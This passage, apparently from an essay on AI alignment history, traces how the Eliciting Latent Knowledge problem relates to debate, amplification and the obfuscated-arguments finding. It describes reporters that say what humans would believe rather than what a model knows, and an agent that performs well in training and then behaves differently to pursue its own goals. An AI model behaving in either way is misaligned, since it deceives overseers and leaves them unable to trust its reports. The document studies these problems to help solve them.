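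Another proposal is to favour reporters that can answer early in the predictor's calculations. Once the predictor has computed that a robber will take the diamond, the translator can report the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because something in it might reveal the robber.

The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that answers as soon as either question is settled would be quicker than the translator, and would say the diamond is safe when it might not be.

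People could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations to see whether they are consistent, as in cross-examination. If two videos are almost identical but one contains an obvious sign of tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only for that video may be imitating a person. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to make its false answers consistent too, perhaps with less work than honest translation would take.

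The authors don't find a method that survives every objection. They originally thought it would be hard to find any training rule that favoured the translator, but by the end they are no longer sure there is a fundamental difficulty, because several of their ideas succeed against the simplest version of the simulator. They are most interested in why a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's are consistent because they reflect the predictor's picture of the world, while the simulator has to work out a consistent story.

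### Did ELK depend on the debate finding?

The role of debate in this chain is the strongest evidence that the finding wasn't the main cause. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and amplification produce AI assistants that do their best to explain honestly what they have found, within the limits of their abilities and resources. They argue that ELK would still be unsolved. If the debate group had found a perfect defence against obfuscated arguments in 2020, the objection about computation and the problem of ontology mismatch would have remained.

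The two problems are still related. To convince a judge that the diamond is safe, a debater would have to show that the predictor's model describes the world correctly, and that the diamond is safe according to that model. The main evidence for the first claim is that the model has predicted a huge amount of data well. Debate has trouble verifying this kind of knowledge, even if nobody is trying to hide an error.

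The ELK report briefly explains why ARC chose this subject. Christiano had spent some time exploring obstacles to debate and amplification, and thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if both worked as hoped. Note 32 lists nine examples of that earlier thinking by him and others, including the post on obfuscated arguments, the original debate paper and several proposals about amplification. So the finding was part of the background, but Christiano thought other difficulties were worse.

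According to the ELK report, he had also come to ontology mismatch through the worry that training might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. Such an agent could perform well in training because doing so served its goals, and then behave very differently. This led him to approaches based on imitative generalisation, which might let people learn what the agent knows without using the agent. But if the agent cares about something that is simple in its own terms, such as what its sensors record, people could have its entire model of the world and still not understand whether its plans were dangerous.

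Barnes presented imitative generalisation to Filan mainly as a way to give debate access to knowledge learned from data. Christiano, on his route to ELK, used it to avoid relying on an agent that might be dangerous, which has little to do with debate.

### A shift that began before December 2020

Some of the relevant ideas were published months before the group reported the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) considered a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. The model might do this by representing what Alice is thinking. People can check its predictions of her words, but they have no direct way to find out what it represents about her thoughts.

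According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, there is probably some information that amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal, would never produce, and this could be a "hard core" of the alignment problem. Obfuscated arguments cause trouble because nobody can find the bad step, whereas with inaccessible information the step-by-step reasoning may never reach the relevant fact.

| Date | Event |
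|---|---|
| February 2020 | The debate group describes the long computation problem |
| 3 June 2020 | Christiano writes about inaccessible information |
| 5 July 2020 | paulfchristiano describes what became imitative generalisation |
| August 2020 | Barnes looks for people to play the dishonest side in debates |
| 23 December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano report the obfuscated arguments problem |
| End of January 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI |
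| December 2021 | Christiano and colleagues publish the ELK report |

The December finding came too late to be the origin of these ideas, but the debate experiments could still have influenced them, because the group already knew about the long computation problem in February. Christiano was one of the group's main researchers, and seeing debaters fail to find errors may have made him more doubtful about step-by-step reasoning in general.

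The problem of matching a model's concepts with human ones was older still. The ELK report notes that many researchers had pointed out similar problems over the previous ten years, and particularly credits people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that was interested in the problem long before ARC took it up. ARC introduced the report as a study of how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and said its main contributions were many possible approaches and a more precise account of the difficulty.

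The best evidence for some influence comes from the 2021 question-and-answer session. Asked which work he was proudest of, Christiano described a line of theory that led from his early proposals to iterated amplification, then to "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification", and then to his current project. According to the December report, obfuscated arguments limit amplification as well as debate, so he may have had them in mind. But he never mentioned the obfuscated arguments problem during the session or said which limits he meant, and inaccessible information was another limit of amplification.

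Christiano did mention a recent change of mind that points more directly to ELK. He had come to think that "tell me what I want to hear" models accounted for more of the long-term problems with generalisation than he had imagined. The long-term problems are those that larger models and more varied data don't fix. Such a model is very close to the human simulator. But he listed this change among his updates about theory, not as something he had learned from the debates.

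Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, had taken part in many of the human debates. The report's search for one failure after another would have been familiar to him, although Christiano had been working on theoretical problems in a similar way for years.

The finding seems to have redirected Barnes much more than Christiano. Barnes gave it as the reason for moving on from debate. Christiano already wanted to return to theory, doubted that amplification could reach everything a model knows, and had already proposed imitative generalisation. The finding probably strengthened those doubts and gave him less reason to continue with human experiments. It may also have affected when he left, but he gave other reasons for that. These conclusions rest largely on a few brief remarks by the researchers about their own motives, so the finding's exact influence is unclear.

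"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" still recommends pushing debate, amplification and similar techniques as far as possible to improve people's understanding if a powerful AI system arrives with little warning. It also recommends training several reporters in different ways and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. Debate would help catch some of the bad reporters, even if it couldn't guarantee a good one.

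### ELK in 2025 and 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change how they saw the problem.

In 2025, researchers who wanted to rely on debate still had no way to verify knowledge learned from many examples. Buhl and colleagues listed this problem among the open difficulties in their safety case that year.

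The limit that Li and colleagues proved in 2026 makes it less likely that new debate rules will be enough. But it doesn't settle whether researchers could learn more by examining a model's internal calculations, as "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposed.

That would bring ELK close to interpretability. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could look at that neuron without training a reporter. ELK is harder when "diamond" corresponds to a complicated pattern across much of the network. Researchers might then find many patterns that seem to mean "the diamond is in the room", including some that really mean "a person would think the diamond is in the room", and would need a way to tell them apart.
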